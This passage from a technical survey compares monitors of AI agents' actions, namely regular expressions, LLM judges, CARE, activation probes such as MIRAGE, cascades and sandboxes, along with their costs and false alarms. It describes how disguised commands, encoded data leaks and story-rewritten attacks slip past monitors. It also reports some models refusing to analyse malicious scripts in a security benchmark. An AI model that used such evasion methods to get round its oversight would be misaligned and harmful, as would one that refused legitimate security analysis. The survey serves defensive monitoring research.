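| Regular expressions | 17.3% | 39.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| LLM judge | 67.3% | 98.4% | 11.3% | 25.2% |
| CARE, all three stages | 75.9% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 11.6% |

The LLM judge caught almost all of the disguised commands, while the regular expressions missed most of them. This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model can detect rewritten commands that simple rules miss. CARE also did well, and its rules alone reached 91.6% recall, which means much of the benefit is available without a model. CARE's F1 score on the same test implies a recall closer to 89%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

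All three detectors did better on the disguised commands than in the main test, and the recall of the regular expressions more than doubled. Disguising a command should not make it easier for a regular expression to match. The 50 original commands were probably more blatant than the average dangerous command in the main test, which would have helped every detector.

The judge may also have had another advantage, because a model can distrust a command that looks scrambled without working out what it does. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, caught only 39.6% of the dangerous commands in the main test but, judging by its F1 score, about 88% of the disguised ones. The disguise itself could have raised suspicion, or the original commands could have been blatantly dangerous before they were disguised.

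Testing the 50 original commands in plain form, and harmless commands rewritten in the same five ways, would help to separate these explanations. The safe commands in the existing test had no added disguise, so the test cannot show how often the judge would block harmless encoding. A judge that reacts mainly to disguise would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Nearly a third of the pool that the safe commands came from contained words that look dangerous, which probably explains why false alarms rose for every detector.

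### Where the order changes

On two other collections, the detectors finished in a different order. One contains ordinary system programs used in ways that get round local restrictions, and the other contains published code that exploits known software flaws. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores for them, with one safe command for each dangerous one:

| Test set | Dangerous commands | Regular expressions | LLM judge | CARE |
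|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main test | 220 | 29.5 | 73.1 | 85.6 |
| Misused system programs | 69 | 51.6 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| Disguised commands | 250 | 56.2 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Published exploit code | 123 | 81.5 | 74.0 | 66.3 |

The 22 regular expressions scored highest on exploit code, and CARE's much larger set of rules scored lowest. Published exploits often contain stock destructive phrases, which are easy to match with keywords. The scores imply that the regular expressions caught about 86 of the 123 exploit snippets and the judge about 88. The judge scored lower because it also flagged 27 safe commands, while the regular expressions flagged two.

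The most worrying result for combined systems is that adding a model stage to CARE's rules increased the rate of harm in one test. Liu and colleagues took 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote when prompted to carry out attacks and ran them in a sandbox. They counted a harm whenever a detector allowed a command and it ran successfully. Without a detector, 74.8% of the commands counted as harms. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, while the rules and model together reduced it only to 52.5%.

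These percentages imply that the model released 92 commands that the rules had stopped, and that 91 of them then ran. In the main test, the model had released only harmless commands. Auto mode's second stage has a milder form of the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged the commands leniently because it had also written them. They leave testing a different judge to future work. They recommend the rules alone where caution matters most, and the full system where interruptions are the greater concern. A command can run without error and do no damage, so the percentages are more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating real harm.

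### Reading what a script hides

A model that labels a disguised command "dangerous" may understand the command or may be reacting only to its appearance. Malware researchers set a task that separates the two by requiring the model to state what the script conceals.

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, planted a network address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs. They made 12 further versions of each program, using methods that ranged from simple rewriting to encryption, and asked five models to find the address. Four models reportedly found every address in the original programs and the unencrypted versions. One of the four, Grok-2, must have missed some, because its total across all versions is about 150 lower than the number of addresses in those programs alone.

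Encryption reduced success to nearly zero for all five models, even though each program contained the key and the code for decrypting the address. The models could read the program but not run it, so they would have had to do the decryption themselves. When they failed, they sometimes made up an address, and the same one accounted for 206 of roughly 225 false answers. Nearly all the false answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models, which also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are several generations old, and current models may not fail in the same way.

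Newer models still have trouble with the deeper disguises in real malware. Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 634 malicious scripts for *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*. Two security experts worked out by hand which web addresses, network addresses and files each script used. The benchmark includes only details that a reader could in principle recover from the script without running it.

Three rule-based tools and ten language models were then tested on listing the same details. The best rule-based tool found 20% of them, and about a quarter of its answers were correct, for an F1 score of 22.4. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 65.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.0. Models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 21.8 and 28.7, so they had little or no advantage over the best rule-based tool.

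The two leading models did well until they had to follow the script's own logic:

| How the script contains the detail | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| In plain view | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| Behind standard, reversible changes | about 80% | about 78% |
| Built up by the script's own logic | 35.4% | 46.1% |

Models also tended to give incomplete answers more often and recover fewer hidden details as scripts grew longer, and recent JavaScript samples averaged 325,600 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused to analyse the scripts, so Kim, Cui and colleagues left both models out of the results. A monitor that refuses to read suspicious code gives no verdict, so the surrounding software needs a rule for whether to treat a refusal as an alarm.

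The researchers also gave Qwen3-8B simple decoding tools and further training, which together raised its precision from 31% to 48%. But tools that only decode strings cannot follow a calculation spread across a program, and the model still recovered no more than 3% of the details that depended on the script's own logic.

A monitor can sometimes avoid having to recover hidden content by refusing a command it cannot interpret or by testing the command first, as Caper does. The script tests are more informative about monitors that must infer an action's effect from text alone.

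### Documents that contain sensitive data

Data-loss-prevention software can similarly use either patterns or language models to check documents that employees upload to chatbots. Most of this software still relies on regular expressions and keywords, according to Davis (2026) in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Davis proposes that both large and small language models could classify this material well because they take context into account.

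Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a similar idea on 1,000 artificial documents. A detector had to label each one as safe or assign it to one of six categories, such as credentials, medical records or malicious content. Dobrovolskyi compared 48 regular expressions with four commercial models and with Beam, a version of the open model Qwen 3.5 27B that had further training for this task:

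| Detector | Correct category | Safe documents flagged | Time per document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular expressions | 52.7% | 12.8% | 0.2 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | about 14 s |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | about 24 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | about 6 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | about 13 s |
| Beam | 95.0% | 2.0% | 4.4 s |

The regular expressions got every medical document and every confidential one wrong because they lacked suitable rules. They mainly look for structured items such as card numbers and access keys. On the other 800 documents, they were right 65.9% of the time. On credentials, where patterns are most useful, they scored 84.0%, compared with 96.0% for Beam and between 99.3% and 100% for the commercial models.

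The four commercial models had high detection rates, but all of them flagged more safe documents than the regular expressions did. A company that replaced its patterns with one of these models and a general prompt might therefore interrupt its staff more often. However, the test was harder than ordinary traffic because many of the safe documents resembled sensitive ones, and the models are more than a year old.

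Accuracy by category can understate how well a detector prevents leaks. Beam labelled 22 of the 100 medical documents as personal information. These counted as errors in the test, but software that blocks both categories would still have stopped the documents.

Beam's lead is probably smaller outside this benchmark. Dobrovolskyi developed both the system and the test, and more than half of Beam's training examples were artificial too. On 500 documents from public sources, Beam scored 93.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.4%, but several of those sources had also supplied training data. On the one source kept out of training, a set of medical transcripts, Beam got 82% right, while all the other models tested got 100%. Two reviewers also checked 200 documents and found 15 mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

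### Reading the model's internal activity

A detector could also look for signs of disguise in the activations of the agent's language model, which are the numbers the model calculates as it reads and writes. A probe can learn which activations accompany a particular behaviour. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses probes to detect when a model encodes data in order to leak it.

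They report most results as AUC, which summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. The letters stand for the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. AUC also has a simpler interpretation, as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(equal scores)

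Suppose a detector gives three harmful cases scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless cases scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUC does not depend on how common harmful cases are, but a high AUC does not guarantee that any threshold will give an acceptable number of false alarms.

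Revankar and colleagues examined eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that nine kinds of encoding produced similar activations within each model. A probe trained on eight of the encodings could detect the one left out of training, with an average AUC between 0.975 and 1.000 depending on the model. A list of patterns, by contrast, covers only the forms its author anticipated.

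MIRAGE takes two readings. The first tracks the model's activations as it writes and raises an alarm if a short run of words scores above a threshold. This reading does not work when the agent asks a tool to do the encoding, because the model then does no encoding itself. The second, taken just before the model starts its answer, indicates whether the model is about to encode the data itself or hand the job to a tool.

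The researchers tested MIRAGE on an agent built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 81 attempted leaks and 45 harmless tasks. The two readings together had an AUC of 0.918 (95% interval 0.857 to 0.957). The agent refused 27 of the attacks on its own. Of the 54 that went ahead, the first reading caught 31 and the second caught 19 of the remaining 23. That makes 50 caught, so the published total of 69 attacks covered out of 81 must include 19 that the agent had already refused.

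The paper's summary greatly exaggerates the advantage over checking the output alone by comparing the 0.918 with an AUC of 0.518. The 0.518 comes from different test material, and from a method that measures only how unusual a language model rates a text. Other methods that read the output did much better on the encoding tests. A classifier based on word frequencies averaged 0.818, and one that passed the finished text back through the same model averaged 0.890, compared with 0.997 for MIRAGE's probe. The text-based classifiers were less reliable, however, and each did far worse on at least one kind of encoding that was missing from its training.

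False alarms depended heavily on the agent's model. On 46 harmless tasks involving encoding, such as explaining how a code works, the probe flagged none with the Qwen model, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Revankar and colleagues attribute this variation to the models themselves, because Phi-3.5's activations are nearly the same when it explains an encoding as when it uses one to leak a password. Adjusting the monitor with 200 harmless examples reduced Mistral-7B's rate to about 5%. A developer would have to repeat such a test for every new model.

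A monitor of this kind needs access to activations while the model is running. The company that operates a model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet normally receive only its text, so they could not install MIRAGE.

It is also unclear how well the probe would work against a model that had learned to avoid it. Revankar and colleagues tried several ways of suppressing the signal, and at the standard threshold every attempt that worked also ruined the encoded message. But unlike Wong, Engels and Nanda, whose model learned to lower a probe's score, they did not train a model against the probe.

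*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a probe with a running total for the whole conversation. The monitor estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret and adds the estimates together, so it could catch a secret leaked in pieces. When the total reaches 90% of a fixed allowance, the monitor removes the most revealing words, and at 100% it blocks the reply. The paper's longer test cases have 20 turns each, with an average of about six small leaks.

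### The comparison still missing

No study found so far tests rules, LLM monitors and dataflow monitors on the same agent trajectories. CARE's evaluation covers rules and LLM monitors, but only on single commands. Shim and colleagues justify FlowSeal's language-model checker by arguing that it should be more robust than regular expressions, which miss information that an agent has restated, and than similarity scores, which fail on short or reorganised text. A test on shared trajectories would show how much difference the checker makes.

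Results from separate tests cannot replace a comparison on the same material. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, and NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the data flows in its own benchmark, but the tests used different cases and counted different events as misses.

A shared test would have to record more than most existing benchmarks do. A secret scanner needs only the exact outgoing text, but an LLM monitor also needs the user's request. A dataflow monitor needs the origin of each piece of data and a list of what every tool can read or write. The test would also need plain and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless actions, to separate the effect of disguise from the difficulty of the task.

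Even a complete set of recordings would not be enough to test every monitor. A secret scanner can check a finished session, but FIDES intervenes during the session, which may change what the agent does next. Researchers would have to run the agent again with each monitor in place, and repeat the runs often enough to distinguish the monitor's effect from the agent's ordinary variation.

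## False alarms, running costs and combined systems

Dangerous commands made up 40% of CARE's main test but are far rarer in everyday use, so a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false there. A detector also has to run on every action, which takes time and money.

### From recall to precision

Let p be the prevalence, or the share of actions that are harmful. If a detector has recall r and false-positive rate q, a share pr of all actions is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − p)q is harmless but flagged anyway. Its precision is therefore

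precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)q)

People who estimate precision by intuition tend to ignore p, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because false alarms among the healthy greatly outnumber the sick.

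Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000 has a precision of about 66%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, its precision falls to about 2%. Recall affects precision much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only to 58%.

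The same calculation works for shell commands. The table uses the rates that Liu and colleagues measured and assumes 100 dangerous commands, first among 10,000 commands (1%) and then among a million (0.01%):

| Detector | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked at 1% | Precision at 1% | Safe commands blocked at 0.01% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular expressions | 17 | none measured | n/a | none measured | n/a |
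| LLM judge | 67 | 1,110 | 6% | 112,000 | 0.06% |
| CARE, rules only | 76 | 180 | 30% | 18,200 | 0.4% |
| CARE, all stages | 76 | 90 | 46% | 9,100 | 0.8% |

The regular expressions blocked no safe commands, but the test contained only 329. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%, or about 90 false blocks per 10,000 safe commands. CARE's rate is based on only three false alarms. A standard 95% interval around it runs from about 0.3% to 2.7%, or roughly 30 to 260 false blocks per 10,000.

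At a prevalence of 0.01%, CARE would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008% for half its alarms to be correct. To demonstrate a rate that low, a tester would have to run CARE on about 40,000 safe commands without a false alarm. A test set of a few hundred commands can rule out a detector that raises false alarms very often, but it is too small to show that the rate is low enough for everyday use.

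### What a false alarm costs

If software blocks a harmless command automatically, the agent can try something else. Anthropic estimates that a false block in Claude Code's auto mode makes the agent retry once.

However, retries do not always recover the lost work. When Liu and colleagues gave agents up to five turns per shell task, the LLM judge still reduced the share of tasks solved from 65.3% to 57.7% and raised the average number of turns from 1.69 to 2.11.

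Small error rates also add up over a session. At auto mode's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming errors are independent. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing people down, but the figure combines correct and mistaken refusals.

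Having people review alerts costs much more. At five minutes per alert, reviewing CARE's 166 alerts at 1% prevalence would take about 14 hours, and reviewing the LLM judge's roughly 1,180 would take about 98 hours. At 0.01% prevalence, reviewing CARE's alerts would take more than 750 hours and still uncover only 76 dangerous commands.

Reviewers may stop paying attention long before they run out of time. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also read an occasional question about the whole task more carefully than a constant stream of questions about single commands.

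Users may also switch off a check that interrupts them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Recall measured in a test doesn't apply to those sessions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which gives users less reason to bypass the checks.

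People also have to maintain these systems by updating rules as commands and key formats change, configuring a sandbox for each new capability, and revising a dataflow monitor's description of what each tool can read or write. Language models can do some of this work. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system in which a model converts a company's policy into yes-or-no questions and checks that run before an agent changes a record. The developers then had to remove 17 questions about an airline's policy because those questions flagged too many ordinary actions. Removing a question stops its false alarms, but the system then misses any violation that only that question would have caught.

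### Tokens, money and delay

An LLM monitor costs more when it reads or writes more text. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, calculate the cost of monitoring a session roughly as

cost = a × tokens read + b × s × tokens written

where a and b are the prices per token and s is the number of answers the monitor gives at each check, since some monitors average several. Written reasoning can increase the output by a factor of 10 to 100.

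The amount of history a monitor reads can matter even more. In a session of 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads only the newest message processes 100,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the whole session after every message processes 5.05 million. Software can avoid much of this extra work by storing the results of processing earlier text. Auto mode's second stage, for example, reuses nearly all of the processing from its first.

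Several studies from 2026 compare language models with checks that cost less to run. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* looks for the first wrong step in records of finished tasks. Its cheaper check is a decision model, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers in one pass and writes no text. *StateMirror* (2026) looks for tool calls based on something the agent made up, and its cheaper check compares each call with the actual project files. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) screens users' requests for harmful content.

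| Task | Check | Cost per 1,000 checks | Typical delay per check |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Find a wrong step | Claude Sonnet 5 | $10.70 to $27.20 | 7.3 to 10.3 s |
| Find a wrong step | Decision model | $0.06 to $0.73 | 0.25 to 0.32 s |
| Catch a mistaken tool call | LLM judges | 1.9 to 19.2 million tokens | 14.5 to 17.7 s |
| Catch a mistaken tool call | Comparison with project files | no tokens | 0.0015 s |
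| Screen a request | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.07 | several seconds |
| Screen a request | Decision model | about $0.01 | about 0.3 s |

None of these tests involved disguised actions, so they are a better guide to prices than to accuracy. The price of a language model's check varies more than 100-fold depending on the model, the length of the text and whether the developer groups requests.

How much a delay matters depends on how long the action takes. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents' tool calls take 16.8 seconds on average, so a 15-second check would nearly double that. But a few very slow calls raise the average, and 70% of Claude's calls finish in under a second, far less time than the check would take.

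A small specialised model can be much faster than a general one. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared safety checks for agents that act in a physical environment. Simple rules added almost no delay, and single calls to specialised models added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds over a whole task. More elaborate uses of language models, such as having several debate an instruction, added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

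The people who use a monitor do not always pay for it. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. Anthropic still pays to run the classifier, so it has a reason to keep the checks cheap.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a more expensive check only on what the cheap one flags. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ and a share f of actions goes on to the second, then

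average cost per action = c₁ + f × c₂

This is cheaper than running the second check on everything only if c₁ is less than (1 − f) × c₂.

In auto mode, the first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls, so the average cost per ordinary call is c₁ + 0.085c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages once. Anthropic gives no prices for the two stages. If the second stage cost ten times as much as the first, the cascade would cost 1.85c₁ per call, over 80% less than the 10c₁ it would cost to run only the second stage on every call.

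CARE sent 23 commands, or 4.2%, to its language model, raising the average delay per command from 0.34 to 2.32 milliseconds. That implies an added delay of about 47 milliseconds for each command the model reviewed. Half of all commands were delayed by 0.24 milliseconds or less, but the slowest 1% were delayed by more than 50. The share sent to the model could be quite different in everyday use, where dangerous commands are rarer.

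Developers can easily overestimate how much a combined system saves. Li used a decision model to release clearly harmless requests, so that a language model reviewed only the remaining 65.6%. This cut the cost of review by 4.3%. The saving had first appeared to be 23.9% because Li had left out the cost of the decision model, which was about a fifth of the reviewer's. A more cautious setting made the combined system 4.7% more expensive than using the reviewer alone. The system was still faster for about a third of requests, which passed in roughly 0.3 seconds instead of waiting several seconds for a review.

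The second stage of a cascade cannot catch anything the first stage lets through, which accounts for all 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed in its main test. The first stage therefore needs high recall, even if it raises many false alarms for the second stage to clear, as auto mode's first stage does.

The first stage's threshold is hard to set precisely because harmful examples are scarce. Li chose thresholds meant to miss 5% of the relevant cases, then tested them on cases not used to choose them. The miss rate exceeded 5% about half the time. On the smaller test sets, it reached 10% to 17% in the worst 5% of trials.

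Sending more actions to the second stage does not always improve safety, because the second stage may let harmful ones through. When Liu and colleagues switched off the rule that lets CARE block access to sensitive files without consulting its model, the model reviewed 88 commands instead of 23, and recall fell from 75.9% to 70.0%. The extra reviews increased the cost and did not change the false-positive rate.

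### Activation probes as a first stage

Activation probes need very little extra computation because the monitored model already calculates its activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed using probes as a first filter before an LLM monitor. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that probes outperformed several language models at recognising harmful prompts, but those models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

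*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best were about as accurate overall as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and otherwise sends the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe's cost, c₁, is so close to zero, nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the requests that the language model reviews. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

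Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the thresholds. At those thresholds, the probe they selected missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. Such rewriting is a form of disguise, and if the probe gives a rewritten request a very low score, the language model never reviews it.

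Probes can also fail on inputs much longer than their training examples. A simple probe that averaged its readings over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The selected probe instead uses the highest average from any short stretch of text, and it missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Google has since used probes based on this research in Gemini, though the study tested only users' requests, not agents' actions.

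The same approach may work for agents' tool calls. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trained probes on the model's activity at the last token of a tool call to predict whether the call was faulty. But a harmful call can be technically correct, so a safety monitor would need different training examples.

Collecting those examples is a one-time cost. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes to stop agents early when they are likely to fail, calculates how many sessions it takes to recover the cost:

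N = D ÷ (s × C − M)

Here D is the cost of the data and training, C is the normal cost of a session, s is the share of that cost the probe saves and M is the cost of running the probe. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring if C is the cost of monitoring a session. Suppose the data costs $10,000, an LLM monitor costs 50 cents per session, and a probe costs one cent and saves 80% of the monitor's cost. The probe pays for itself after about 25,600 sessions. A developer who has to retrain the probe for each new model may never reach that number.

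Customers without access to activations could use a decision model instead, but not for every task. Li tested whether two of these models could detect personal information in text. One wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the texts from which the information had been removed, and the other did worse than chance. Li concluded that pattern matching and software that recognises names should still be used to find personal information in outgoing text.

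### Blocking now or auditing later

A check can block an action only if it finishes before the action runs. Pramod and colleagues therefore measured both whether and when monitors raised an alarm. They gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the tool call that completed the harm.

In one set of simulated sessions, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless sessions, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones, but the first alarm came within the set period in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often in response to preparations that did no harm. Blocking the session at that point would still have prevented the harm, but on weaker evidence.

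Monitors had less time in sessions with planted instructions, because the period typically covered only two messages instead of ten. The best monitor still raised its first alarm in time in 95% of these sessions. A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for most real uses, since it means interrupting one in ten harmless sessions.

Developers also have to choose what happens when a blocking check fails. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code refuses an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict. This is safer than letting the action run, but an outage can stop legitimate work. By contrast, after the system in *Think Before You Act* has rejected two versions of a change, it lets the next one through unchecked so that the agent cannot get stuck. That may be reasonable for customer service, but it would be a poor rule for blocking credential leaks, because the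 agent could succeed by trying a third time.

An audit after the session can take hours without delaying anyone, so developers can batch sessions and run the monitor when computing power is cheap. *Our Own Jev* (2026) reports that a leading language model judged 1,000 finished sessions for about $6.30. A model with 4 billion parameters took about three minutes on one graphics processor. For a collection of 148,000 records, the larger model would take three days and cost roughly $1,000, while the smaller one would take about seven hours of processor time. At the lower price, a developer can audit every session instead of a sample. This matters for rare incidents, because auditing a random 5% of sessions would miss about 95% of them.

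An audit is most useful when someone can still limit the damage. If an agent leaks an access key, the key's owner can cancel it, perhaps before anyone uses it. Nobody can take back customer records once an outsider has copied them, so the check has to run before the data leaves.

### Controls that do not need to recognise content

Some controls work however an agent disguises its actions, because they do not depend on recognising anything. In the payment example, the developer could move the live key from the configuration file to a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the network. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the payment service. The agent never has the key, so it cannot leak it in any form.

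The protection works only if the agent cannot read the proxy's files or memory. The proxy must also add the key only to requests for the payment service, or the agent could have it sent elsewhere, and it must remove the key from any reply that repeats it. Someone has to configure all this for each service the agent uses.

A proxy keeps the key secret but does not stop the agent from misusing it. The agent could still refund the wrong customer, or request customer records through the proxy and then leak them. The developer can limit the damage by giving the proxy a key that permits only test payments. If the agent's job includes real refunds, a monitor still has to judge whether the user wanted each one.

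Limits on destinations also work on disguised data, and they protect customer records as well as keys. However, many organisations share the same large hosting sites, so an agent allowed to reach GitHub may also be able to push code to a stranger's repository there. Auto mode sets a narrower limit, trusting the repository addresses configured when the session started but not any added or changed later.

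Destination limits also cause false alarms, for example when an agent needs a software package from an unfamiliar server. They do not prevent harm within the permitted area, such as an agent deleting the team's database, so monitors still have to cover those cases.

Developers can also make monitors more precise by confining most actions to a sandbox where they can do little harm. In the Codex snapshot, only 720 of 10,000 actions left the sandbox, and the reviewer refused 7 of them. Suppose those 7 were the only harmful actions, and a monitor had 90% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate. If it judged all 10,000 actions, it would raise about 40 false alarms, and its precision would be about 14%. Judging only the 720 that left the sandbox would reduce the false alarms to about three and raise precision to about 69%. This works only if the sandbox prevents serious harm.
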